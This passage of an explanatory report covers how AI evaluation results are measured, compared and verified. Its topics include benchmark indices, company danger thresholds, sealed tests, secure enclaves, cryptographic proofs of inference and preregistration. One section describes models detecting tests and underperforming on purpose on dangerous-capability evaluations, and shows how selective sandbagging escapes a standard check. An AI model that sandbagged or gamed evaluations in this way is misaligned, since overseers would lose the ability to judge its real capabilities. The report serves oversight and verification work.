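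The choice of benchmarks also affects the result. Splitting one benchmark arbitrarily in half would roughly double its weight, because the method uses average scores and does not account for the connection between the halves. Scores change whenever Epoch AI adds new data, even for models that nobody has re-tested, so ECI values are best compared within the same update. Two organisations can also use different scales under the same name. According to *Epoch AI*, an online reference page about the organisation, Anthropic built an internal version with hundreds of mostly private benchmarks, and its values are not directly comparable with the public ones.

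Google DeepMind funded the paper, and two of its five authors work there, although Epoch AI has full rights over the index. Epoch AI publishes the code, so outsiders can recalculate the scale without benchmarks they distrust. When Ho and colleagues removed random sets of benchmarks, estimated yearly progress stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units in 95% of cases, compared with 0.55 for the full set. The overall trend is fairly robust, but this is little evidence that any two neighbouring models are in the right order.

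### NIST's version with individual items

In February 2026 NIST published a related method that avoids several of these problems. For the report, AI 800-3, Keller and colleagues tested 22 models on GPQA Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. They ran the tests themselves instead of collecting scores from companies, and had the result for every item. They used a generalised linear mixed model, which estimates each AI model's ability and each item's difficulty together, much as item response theory does.

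The report separates accuracy on the given items from accuracy on the wider set of items they represent. For the wider set, the mixed model gave about the same scores as a simple average, but with narrower intervals. The intervals are narrower because the model makes extra assumptions about how abilities and difficulties vary. If those assumptions are wrong, the intervals may be too narrow. Testers can check some of the assumptions against the data.

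The method also shows why two tests with the same average score may need different follow-up. A set of models averaged about 83% on each of two parts of BIG-Bench Hard, one with questions about simple tables of data and one about whether arguments are logically valid. On the table questions, the models were fairly consistent when a question was repeated, but their performance varied a lot from one question to another. On the logic questions, the same question more often got different results on different runs. To get a more precise score, a tester would do best to add new questions to the table test and more runs to the logic test.

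This is a sounder basis for comparing models than joining published averages, but it covers only three benchmarks and requires one organisation to run all the tests. The Rosetta Stone method takes little work because it reuses existing scores, including those from tests that nobody can repeat. The two methods could be combined if developers published their item-level results and tested their models with at least one shared harness.

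### How three companies set their thresholds

A licensing board uses a cut score to decide who passes. AI companies make a similar decision about dangerous abilities. Each leading developer has a safety framework that describes levels of ability at which a model could help cause severe harm, and the developer announces which levels a new model has reached.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical abilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and has two levels, High and Critical. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two chemical and biological levels, which the company calls CB-1 and CB-2. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has "critical capability levels" for severe harm and, in some areas, lower "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe. The biological thresholds that look most alike are these:

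| | OpenAI, High | Anthropic, CB-1 | Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets help | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree | Actors with low to medium resources |
| What the model enables | Creating known biological or chemical threats | Making or obtaining, and deploying, weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Additional expected harm at a severe scale, including from radiological or nuclear weapons |
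| Amount of help | "Meaningful" | "Significant" | Enough to cause that harm in the company's reference scenarios |
| Compared with | Tools available in 2021 | Not stated | No generative AI |

The OpenAI wording is quoted from the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. None of the three definitions includes a number of correct answers or completed tasks. Companies have to decide how their test results relate to the definitions, and they do so in different ways.

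OpenAI's most recent change of level was in cybersecurity. It rates a model Critical if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from only a general goal. OpenAI had rated the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol only High. On August 7, 2026, its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, based on internal tests and expert assessments, the company could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached Critical. When OpenAI released Astra as GPT-6 Astra four weeks later, its *Safety overview* (2026) stated that the model met the threshold.

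In its September verdict on biology, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. A model reaches CB-2 if a well-funded team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred, to develop and deploy a new weapon with catastrophic potential. MCNAIR independently reviewed the public evidence and found that the verdict rested mostly on exercises in which experts and non-experts tried to use the model for such work. The model failed to show the strategic judgement, original ideas and well-calibrated technical advice that a specialist would provide. Only people can assess most of these qualities, so two panels could disagree about them.

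Google DeepMind adds an earlier step. Its "early warning evaluations" test specific threat scenarios, and a result above an "alert threshold" means the model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. Staff, with outside experts if necessary, then judge how close the model is. Google sets the alert thresholds from test results, expert opinion and other information, and can change them. In November 2025 it judged that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached any critical level. It made this judgement under the previous version of the framework, before it introduced the tracked biological level in April 2026.

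### Does "below the threshold" mean the same thing?

Developers' thresholds differ enough to change a verdict. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5, the predecessor of Mythos 5.1, was below its CB-2 threshold, though much less clearly than earlier models. It also thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Both can be true because a model reaches CB-2 only if it can replace a rare specialist, and helping a capable team falls short of that. Google's level 1 covers actors with low to medium resources, so the same help to a well-resourced team would not count towards it. Mythos 5 would have crossed a threshold set at any significant help to such a team.

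The baselines differ too. Anthropic's baseline for CB-2 is a world with only the best AI models of 2023, while Google's is a world without generative AI. If a new model helped a team exactly as much as the best models of 2023 did, Anthropic would count no additional help, but Google might count a good deal.

In cybersecurity, OpenAI defines Critical mainly by what the model can do without people, while Google's level depends on the harm that attackers could do with it. A model that made expert hackers ten times faster but needed a person at every step could reach Google's level without reaching Critical. A fully autonomous model might reach Critical but not Google's level if defenders could use similar models to fix software flaws before attackers exploited them. Anthropic's table of thresholds has no row for cyberattacks, but the lack of a verdict is not evidence that its models are less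 dangerous than Astra. Anthropic does report cyber results, and Mythos 5 was the strongest model it had tested at the time.

The companies may also require different amounts of evidence. Suppose each thinks there is a 30% chance that its model has crossed a capability threshold. A company that acts as soon as it can't rule this out will treat the model as above the threshold, while one that goes with the more likely answer will announce that it is below. OpenAI took the first approach with Astra in August. Anthropic's judgement on Mythos 5.1 looks closer to the second, although the company kept its existing biological safeguards on the public version.

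The companies admit much of this. Anthropic says in its policy that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold, and that developers may have very different views of good risk assessment. Google DeepMind says its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, describes the latest version of the framework as an improvement but finds it still relies on internal judgement.

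Angoff's method could make the choice of cut score more explicit. Experts would estimate how well a barely dangerous model, rather than a barely qualified candidate, would do on each task. If companies used the same tasks, harness and cut score, "below" would mean the same thing in all their reports, and readers could see how close each model was to the cut score.

However, a panel's estimates would be much less reliable than those for a nursing exam. Experts who set a nursing standard have worked with hundreds of new nurses and seen which ones were safe. Nobody has comparable experience with models that were just capable enough to help cause a catastrophe. The tasks are also only substitutes for making a weapon, so a model could pass many of them and still be of little use to an attacker. A shared cut score would make the three verdicts comparable, but nobody would yet know whether it was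 set in the right place.

### Where models differ from human candidates

Exam candidates want to pass, so a board can usually assume that they are doing their best. An AI developer, however, has commercial reasons to prefer a result below a danger threshold, and weak prompts, missing tools or a small budget make that result more likely even if nobody intends it. A strong result is therefore fairly direct evidence that a system is above the threshold, but a weak result is evidence that it is below only if the testers tried hard enough to get a strong one. Google DeepMind tries to address this by testing with the tools and computing power that attackers would probably use.

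A licence also assumes that the person who passed the exam is the one who does the work. A nurse's knowledge may change over time, but a company can replace a model overnight and keep its name. Google DeepMind makes a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model. It repeats the assessment for later versions only if the model has gained meaningful new abilities and the company believes that these could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk. This saves a lot of testing, but the original judgement then covers versions that have not been fully assessed. The tests also change. OpenAI (2026) updated some of its alignment evaluations within three weeks of releasing GPT-6 Astra and added the model's results on the updated tests to the system card.

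Retries matter more for models than for people. A candidate with a 1% chance of passing an exam would need many years of sittings to have a good chance of getting a licence. An attacker can run a model 300 times in a day, and if each attempt independently has a 1% chance of breaking into a system, the chance that at least one succeeds is 95%. A model that fails 99 tests out of 100 can therefore be dangerous in cybersecurity, where an attacker knows at once whether an attempt has worked. The argument is weaker for biological weapons, because checking each suggestion may take weeks in a laboratory.

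Copies create a different problem for ordinary users. A hundred surgeons at a hospital have different weaknesses, and a gap in one surgeon's training affects only that surgeon's patients. But a hundred copies of a model all have the same weaknesses. If an exam misses a weakness, every copy will make the same mistake, so the hospital can't rely on one copy to catch another's errors as it might with two surgeons.

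A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently than it would in use. Human candidates always know that they are in an exam, but this does no harm when the exam measures the best they can do. In a test for dangerous abilities, a model could do badly on purpose, and the developer might conclude that it lacks the ability. Anthropic warns in its policy that models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests, and Google DeepMind has a tracked level for models with enough situational awareness and stealth to undermine human control.

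The closest human parallel to testing a model that may fail on purpose is assessing people who might gain from seeming impaired, such as claimants for injury compensation. Psychologists sometimes give them very easy questions with two possible answers, because someone who gets far fewer than half right must know the answers and be avoiding them. The same check would catch a model that did this, but not one that answered the easy questions correctly and deliberately failed only the dangerous tasks, because a model that lacked the ability would produce the same results.

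## Can an outsider check a result without seeing the model or the test?

Outsiders can rarely check a leading model's published score by running the same items on the same model, because the developer guards the weights (the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves) and the evaluator often guards the items. Both have good reasons. Weights are expensive to produce, and someone who stole them could run the model without its safeguards. Evaluators want to prevent contamination and, in some fields, the spread of hazardous material.

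Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call this a mutual privacy problem, meaning that each side may need something the other wants to keep private. Testing through a company's ordinary interface keeps the model's weights private but exposes the test questions, because the company's servers must receive each question before the model can answer it. Bucknall et al. give this as a reason why OpenAI's o3 was tested only on a "semi-private" set of ARC-AGI puzzles and not on the fully held-out set.

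Outside evaluators usually send their test prompts to the developer, sometimes under a contract that forbids the developer to log them. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write that they know of no outside evaluator who has received a leading model's weights so that a benchmark could stay secret.

### Five ways to check

| Method | What it can show | Does the developer see the items? | Whom or what readers must trust |
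|---|---|---|---|
| Re-running through a public interface | The service gets about the same score today | Yes | The developer, about which model answered |
| Inspecting logs | The recorded answers add up to the reported score | Yes, if it ran the test | The developer, about whether the logs are genuine and complete |
| Sealed test set | Every model faced the same unseen items and scoring | No, if the neutral body runs the model itself | The neutral body |
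| Secure enclave | The software that both sides approved is what ran | No | The chip maker, the cloud operator and whoever reviewed the code |
| Cryptographic proof | Particular weights produced particular answers | Yes | The mathematics and the proof software |

An outsider can re-run a public benchmark cheaply, and a similar score is good evidence that the developer didn't invent its result. A lower score is harder to interpret, because the outsider may have used a different harness or the developer may have changed the model.

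Researchers have tried to identify models from features of their answers, such as how they continue Wikipedia passages or which mistakes they repeat near the edge of their knowledge. *CertClaim* (2026) points out that these methods characterize each model in only one configuration, so an honest provider that changes its system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message) may appear to have swapped the model.

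Logs contain the prompts, answers and tool calls, so an outsider can regrade the answers and look for cheating, as METR's reviewers do with their own runs. But when the developer ran the test, it also wrote the logs, so they can't prove which weights produced the answers or that no run is missing. A digital signature doesn't solve this. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) argues that a signed receipt is only a statement by the party whose honesty is in question.

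### NIST's sealed tests

A neutral body can hold the test items and test different developers' models. NIST launched one such programme, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), in July 2026. Data providers give it an original dataset and a task, and developers volunteer their models. NIST (2026) promises in its road map to test all the models with the same data and metrics and to publish the scores with their uncertainty. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, the agency protects both data and models as "controlled unclassified information", a US government category for material that is sensitive but not secret.

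AITE still requires both sides to trust NIST, but they don't have to trust each other. It also avoids the mix of testers and harnesses that makes companies' own tables hard to interpret.

The programme is still very small. It began with three image-analysis tasks and results from one model, which NIST's *AITE Test Results* calls "Example Model 1". The model is open-source and dates from autumn 2025. In mid-August it was still the only one listed. Lower scores are better on all three tasks:

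| Task | Items | Measure | Score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether an electrical measurement shows two quantum dots, one or none | 641 | Mean squared error | 0.27 (0.24 to 0.30) |
| Decide whether a set of genetic variants is correct | 10,000 | Average error rate | 0.561 (0.549 to 0.572) |
| Say whether three video frames show a public safety event | 3,000 | Detection cost | 0.069 (0.031 to 0.104) |

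The genetics result is worse than guessing. The measure gives equal weight to the rates of the two kinds of error, so tossing a coin would average 0.5. The quantum dot result may be no better than guessing. A model that always gave each of the three answers a probability of one third would score 0.22, if each image has one right answer and the error is averaged over the three probabilities. The public safety score is not a 7% error rate, because it weights missed events and false alarms differently.

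Readers can learn almost nothing about the leading models from these results, but the results do show that NIST can run a sealed test and report its uncertainty. NIST hopes to have hundreds of tasks eventually. It warns that performance on the current ones may not carry over to new data.

### How a secure enclave works

Some developers won't hand their weights to anyone, even a government agency. Another solution is a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents the machine's operator cannot read. The chip encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory with a key that it creates when the enclave starts and destroys when the enclave stops.

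The chip also produces an attestation, signed evidence of the software running inside it. As each layer of software loads, the system computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. The chip signs the hashes with a key derived from secret numbers the manufacturer built into the chip, and the manufacturer publishes certificates so that anyone can check the signature. Whoever requests the attestation supplies a random number that must appear in it, so nobody can pass off an old attestation as new.

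A valid attestation shows which software is running but not whether it is safe. A program that copied every test item to the developer would still get a valid attestation. Users therefore need to read the source code, build the program themselves and check that its hash matches the attested one, or rely on someone who has done so.

Trask and colleagues describe a test between two parties as follows:

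1. The developer prepares the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator prepares the items and the code for the test.
2. One of them starts the enclave and pays for it. This party can switch the enclave off but has no other special power.
3. Both request an attestation and compare the hashes with the ones they expect.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, they exchange mock versions of the model and the items to develop it.
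5. Both upload their real files and code through encrypted connections.
6. Each reviews the other's code and approves it. Nothing runs without both approvals.
7. The enclave runs the test and sends the result to whoever the parties agreed should receive it.

The code itself may contain trade secrets, which makes step 6 difficult. The proposed solution lets each party black out parts of its code, as long as software guarantees that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list. The list could include a function that adds two arrays of numbers, for example, because it can't send a test question over the internet.

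### The double-blind test of Gemini

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first use of this procedure on a company's closed model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) calls the procedure "double-blind" because the evaluator couldn't see the weights and Google couldn't see the prompts. The nonprofit OpenMined supplied PySyft, the software that managed the uploads and approvals.

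The pilot had two runs. In the first, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark made by the MLCommons consortium. AILuminate has 12,000 public and 12,000 private prompts per language, according to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*. The prompts for this run came from a reserve that no model had processed. In the second, Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context.

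For the run with AVERI, Google streamed the weights into an enclave on its own cloud service. The enclave used one NVIDIA H100 graphics processor (GPU) and an Intel processor that encrypts its memory. AVERI encrypted its prompts before sending them. In the general design, the evaluator receives only summary results, but in this run the model's full answers left the enclave, and AVERI decrypted them for its staff to grade. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that Google could not see the prompts or the responses.

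Trask and colleagues report no scores. Their main finding is that legal agreements and code review, not computing power, now limit this kind of test. They put the computing overhead at less than 5%, but that figure comes from NVIDIA and was not measured in the pilot.

The pilot also fell short of its design in ways that matter to a sceptical outsider. Gemini depends on proprietary software that Google couldn't replace with open-source parts in time, so nobody outside Google could inspect all the code. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Outsiders can't rebuild the exact operating system that ran in the enclave, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

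An enclave is meant to be safe unless the cloud operator and the chip maker collude. In this test, the cloud operator was also the developer, the party AVERI wanted to hide its prompts from. The arrangement is weaker than the word "cryptographic" may suggest, but it is still much better than sending prompts through an ordinary interface, where the developer can read them. A second cloud company and an independent attestation service would make it stronger.

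AILuminate's prompts ask for help with things like weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and graders judge whether the model's answers are harmful. The pilot therefore demonstrated a procedure but did not measure Gemini's capabilities or compare them with a rival's. To compare capabilities, the evaluator would have to run models from at least two companies with the same items, budget and scoring. Each company would have to approve the code, and might object to a harness that suited another company's model better.

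*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes an earlier pilot of the idea, which OpenMined ran in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. Anthropic provided GPT-2, an old public model, and the institute provided five rows of a public biology dataset, so there was nothing secret to protect. The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on one call. Moving the files, running the model and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds. People spent the rest, about 96% of the time, agreeing on what to run. The Gemini test used real secrets from two organisations, and its organisers met the same bottleneck.

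Larger models will bring technical problems too. At one byte per parameter, the weights of a trillion-parameter model would fill at least 13 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each. Enclaves would have to span many machines, and the timing of messages between them could leak information about the model. Even so, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed in March 2026 to research confidential evaluations with OpenMined, according to *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026).

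### Proving an answer with mathematics

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing its private inputs. An AI developer first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint of the model's weights that it can't later match to different weights. With each answer, the developer can then supply a proof that the committed weights produced that answer. An outsider can check the proof without seeing the weights or trusting a chip maker.

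The check can be much quicker than the original computation. Most of a language model's work is adding up products of numbers. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes a method called sumcheck, which verifies very long sums in a few steps. A sum of 2^n terms takes n rounds, so about a billion terms take 30. In each round, the checker sends a random number and the developer replies with a short formula that has to fit its earlier replies. A developer that lied about the total would almost certainly give an inconsistent reply. For operations that aren't simple sums, the developer proves that every input-output pair it used is in a table of permitted pairs.

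Generating the proof is the expensive part, because it has to account for every intermediate number in the computation. Costs have fallen quickly, however:

| System | Model | Text covered | Tokens proved per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | 2,048 tokens | 2.6 |
| Sable (November 2026) | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 44 |
| FlashProve (November 2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion, about 17 billion of them active per token | 1,024 tokens | 110 |

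Anthropic built FlashProve with academic and industry partners. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same Llama model. At FlashProve's rate, proving that many tokens takes about nine seconds. The speeds are only roughly comparable because each system ran on a different kind of GPU, though both used just one.

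To produce a proof, FlashProve still needs about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary software takes to process the same text, and 94 times at the heaviest load, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). Each proof is about 19 megabytes, and a customer can check it in 17 seconds without a GPU.

For a test with short answers, the cost and time are already manageable. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports that proving a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents and takes 92.5 seconds. Proving 500 such requests would cost $32 and take about 13 hours on one GPU. Sable isn't zero-knowledge, though. A company that used it with a closed model would leak the weights after about 20,000 proofs, so it suits models whose weights are already public.

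FlashProve can't yet check agent evaluations, the tests where harness and budget matter most. It is limited to 1,024 tokens of context, while a single attempt at one of UK AISI's cyber ranges can use 10 million tokens. Even without that limit, an attempt of that length would take FlashProve about 25 hours.

Faster methods provide less certainty. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that checks only the numbers along selected paths through the network. It commits to the whole computation in 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM needs 388 seconds to prove a run of a 7-billion-parameter model. But it reveals some of the weights on those paths.

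Zero-knowledge proofs also solve only half of the dilemma. They hide the weights from the evaluator, but the developer has to see the test items to run the model on them. The developer can partly make up for this by publishing its commitment before it receives the items, because it then can't train the committed model on them without changing the fingerprint.

In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the developer first commits to its weights, an auditor then chooses some texts, and the developer proves how well the committed model does on them by the measure used in training. Proving the main operations for 512 tokens took 131 seconds with a 13-billion-parameter model. This method comes closer than any other published one to proving an evaluation result, although it proves a training measure and not a benchmark score. The auditor needs fresh texts for the next model because the developer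 has seen the old ones.

### Is it the model that customers receive?

A verified score is of little use to customers if they get a different model from the one tested. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a company could submit one version for evaluation and sell another, perhaps because the safest version is not the most useful. They suggest giving every version an identifier that reveals nothing else about it. An identifier helps honest companies avoid confusion, but outsiders still need evidence that it belongs to the model answering them.

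The Gemini pilot did not supply this evidence. The attestation covered the software in the enclave, and Google uploaded the weights separately. Trask and colleagues describe no step in which AVERI compared the uploaded weights with those behind Google's public service.

Cryptographic proofs could close this gap, since a customer could check replies against the same commitment that the evaluator used. Customers wouldn't need a proof of every reply. If a provider secretly used a cheaper model for 5% of its replies, a customer who demanded proofs for 60 random replies would have a 95% chance of catching it. The customer would have to choose the replies after receiving them, so that the provider couldn't use the promised model only for the ones it had to prove. At FlashProve's 72-fold overhead, proving one reply in a thousand would add about 7% to the GPU time for processing the text.

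The main obstacle is that the provable model differs slightly from the one companies serve. Ordinary systems use floating-point arithmetic, whose rounding varies slightly with the hardware and how it groups requests. FlashProve and Sable instead prove an integer version with exact rounding. Solberg reports that the most likely next token differs between FlashProve's integer model and the 16-bit original at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another.

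Small differences add up over a long reply. If the two versions had a 93.2% chance of agreeing on each token, independently of the others, they would agree on every token of a 200-token reply less than once in a million times. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the integer model throughout, which is unsurprising at that rate. A company could serve the integer version to customers, with some loss of quality. Sable's versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on two benchmarks, a small difference for most users but enough to reverse a close ranking.

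Song proposes to leave the ordinary service unchanged and prove only random samples of its computation, allowing for rounding. If half of the computation is wrong, each sample misses the fault half of the time, and the probability that 105 samples all miss it is 2^−105. This default setting gives no guarantee against a provider that cheats on slightly less than half of the work. Lowering the threshold from half to 10% takes 691 samples and about 6.6 times as much work to prove. Song has proved full responses only with small models so far.

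Matching weights would not be enough to verify a result, since Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 got different scores from the same underlying model. A useful commitment would also have to cover the system prompt, the safeguards, the effort setting and any harness the company supplies. Song's design includes hidden prompts and sampling rules, but FlashProve does not cover random sampling or the software around the model.

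### Faulty items and weak elicitation

An enclave runs a test item whether or not the item is faulty, and secrecy makes faults harder to find. OpenAI's engineers could audit SWE-bench Verified because they could read its tasks, but outsiders can't read the items in a sealed test. The test's holder can let a few independent experts inspect the items under a confidentiality agreement, and can publish old items after replacing them.

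Verification also doesn't show that the testers tried hard enough. In an enclave, ARC Prize could have obtained a valid attestation for GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3 as easily as for its 100%. Attestation does record the harness and settings, so the two parties can't later disagree about what they ran. If the parties publish the approved code, outsiders can judge the elicitation for themselves, with more information than most system cards provide.

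### Withheld runs and preregistration

A developer could run a test ten times in an enclave, get ten valid attestations and publish only the best result. Trask and colleagues cite a real case of selective reporting, in which a leading lab tested 27 private variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, and published the top scorer.

Such selection can produce an apparent lead where none exists. If 27 variants are equally good and their scores have independent standard errors of 2 points, the highest score will on average be about 4 points too high. The published score would come from a real run, so checking that run would not reveal the problem.

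Preregistration is a partial answer. Before the test, the developer publishes its plan in a register that records the date and that the developer can't edit. The plan should specify the model version, items, harness, budget, number of trials and scoring rule, and commit the developer to publishing the result whatever it is. Outsiders can then look for registered tests with no published score. Medical researchers register clinical trials for the same reason.

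The plan can also settle awkward choices in advance. For example, OpenAI could have stated how it would treat SWE-bench Verified tasks that failed to run. Testers could still tune prompts on a separate set of items, and could depart from the plan for a good reason if they said so.

A company may not want to reveal before launch that a model exists, so it could register a hash of the plan and publish the plan later. The register would have to show how many hashes each company had entered. Otherwise, a company could register 27 plans and reveal only the one with the best result.

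Preregistration works poorly for public benchmarks, since a developer can run the test in private and register it only after seeing a good result. It works much better with sealed items, because only the holder can run them and so knows about every attempt. NIST's *AITE Overview* says that the agency posts results for all submitted systems and names the organisations that submitted them. This is stronger than a developer's promise, because a company can't withdraw a bad result after seeing it.

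The double-blind procedure lets the parties decide who receives the result, so they could agree to send it only to the developer. An evaluator that wants to prevent the developer from hiding a bad result should insist, before approving the code, that both parties receive the score and that either may publish it.

Even a complete list of official runs leaves room for selection. A developer can rehearse on similar items, enter only the variant it expects to do best, or stay out of a voluntary programme. In tests for dangerous abilities, where a low score suits the developer better, it could publish the lowest of several results. A preregistered plan for such a test should therefore require the developer to report the highest score from any set-up it tried.

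## Who vouches for the evaluators, and what do laws require?

A secure enclave can show which software ran, but not whether the evaluator knew how to test the model or was free to publish an unwelcome result. Outsiders comparing two third-party results therefore also need to know about the evaluators and the access they had. Suppose one evaluator had five days with a model that refused dangerous questions, and another had a month with a model whose safeguards were off. If only the second found a dangerous ability, readers can't tell whether the results differ because of the models or because of the access.

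### How other laboratories show that they are competent

People who drink tap water can't check the laboratory that measured its lead content, but they can often find out whether the laboratory is accredited under ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories. It is a counterpart of the standard for organizations that certify people. An accreditor examines the laboratory's staff, equipment, methods and records, and looks for threats to its impartiality. Accreditation covers only particular kinds of test, so a laboratory accredited to test water for lead may not be accredited to test fruit for pesticides.

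Good procedures don't guarantee correct answers, so accredited laboratories also take part in proficiency tests where suitable ones exist. A coordinator sends portions of the same sample to many laboratories without telling them the expected result, and usually gives each laboratory a z-score:

z = (x − X) / σ.

Here x is the laboratory's result, X is the value the coordinator assigned to the sample, and σ is the spread the coordinator considers acceptable. A z-score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory. If the score is beyond 3 in either direction, the laboratory has to find out what went wrong. If the water contains 10 micrograms of lead per litre and σ is 1, a laboratory that reports 10.8 passes with a z-score of 0.8, and one that reports 13.5 fails with 3.5.

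AI evaluators could run such tests more easily in one respect, because every copy of an open model is identical, whereas two bottles of water may differ slightly. But nobody knows a model's true score in advance, while a coordinator can add a known amount of lead to water. The evaluators' average is a poor substitute for the true score if they all fail to bring out what the model can do. A coordinator could avoid this problem by training a model to hide a particular ability and seeing which evaluators find it.

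### Three institutes test one model

The nearest AI equivalent is a series of joint exercises by the International Network, the group of nine countries and the EU that also wrote the guidance on prompts and scoring. Its name at the time was the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In October and November 2024, the US, UK and Singapore institutes tested Meta's open model Llama-3.1 405B. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) explains that the institutes wanted to learn about testing rather than about the model, so it didn't matter that the public benchmarks they used were probably saturated.

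The institutes' scores can be compared on two of these benchmarks. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems, and SQuAD2.0 is a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the text. The SQuAD2.0 scores include partial credit for answers that overlap with the correct one.

| Institute | GSM8K | SQuAD2.0 | Set-up for SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2% (first result 89.9%) | 77.5% | Four worked examples, basic instructions, no written reasoning |
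| UK | 94.8% | 73.3% | No examples, basic instructions, no written reasoning |
| US | 96.4% | 82.7% | No examples, detailed instructions, written reasoning |

On GSM8K, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. The US and Singapore used the same examples, yet Singapore's first score was 6.5 points lower, a difference of about 86 of the 1,319 problems. The institutes shared their code and logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to different token limits for the model's reasoning and different methods of extracting its final answers. A model could solve a problem and get no credit because it ran out of tokens or stated the answer in an unexpected format.

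If a coordinator had assigned a value of 96% and a σ of 1 point, Singapore's z-score would have been −6.1 for its first result and 0.2 for its corrected one. A proficiency test would have revealed the problem, but the institutes needed the logs to explain it. The UK's score is 1.6 points below the US's, about twice the standard error of an unpaired comparison, so some difference in method probably remained after the correction.

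The SQuAD2.0 scores differ by up to 9.4 points because the US institute let the model reason before answering and spent extra time improving its prompt. Each score was a fair result for its own set-up, so debugging could not remove the difference. The institutes tried reporting a range of scores from different set-ups, which is more informative than choosing one. A regulator who received only the UK's report would not have known that another competent institute could get a much higher score from the same model.

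The experts met weekly and used the same open model and simple questions, which made agreement more likely. An evaluator working alone to test agents can make many more mistakes of this kind and has no second result to check against.

### Later exercises

The second exercise, in February 2025, examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the UK led it, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australia's Department of Industry, 2025). Singapore ran the multilingual tests and other institutes judged the answers in their own languages, so the results give little evidence of whether another institute would have got the same scores.

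The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes its two parts. In the first, Singapore ran about 1,500 tasks in nine languages on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two AI models acted as agents, and two others judged whether the agents had behaved safely. Human annotators disagreed with one judge's verdicts about 23% of the time and with the other's about 28%. Two evaluators using different AI judges could therefore report quite different pass rates from the same transcripts.

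In the second part, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open models on Cybench and Intercode, two benchmarks of hacking tasks. They agreed on a baseline of ten trials per task, a limit of 2.5 million tokens and a temperature of 0.7. Each institute then varied different settings. This was useful research on test conditions, but it did not compare the institutes with each other.

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that doubling the token limit hardly helped either model. Newer models, by contrast, improved with much larger budgets on UK AISI's cyber ranges. Changing the prompt lowered one model's average on Intercode from 67.5% to 62.0%. Setting the same temperature did not give the two models the same randomness, because another setting restricted one model to the 64 most likely tokens at each step while the other had no such limit.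 The full report and UK AISI's summary differ on which model was more sensitive to temperature.

Evaluators also have to check that their test environments work. The models ran into faults in the environment on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. Most of these tasks could still be solved another way, but an evaluator with a more reliable environment might have reported higher scores.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) looks at what each of the ten members did in the three exercises. The institutes that led an exercise always ran the models. Kenya and Canada have no documented runs in any of the exercises. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them and provided the scoring method. Taking part in a joint exercise is therefore not evidence that an institute can run an evaluation by itself.

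Laboratories in other fields take proficiency tests regularly and can lose their accreditation if they keep failing. In AI, three institutes have compared their results on one model, and nothing depended on the outcome. Adan and colleagues found no published exercise of this kind after July 2025.

### Rules that evaluators have written for themselves

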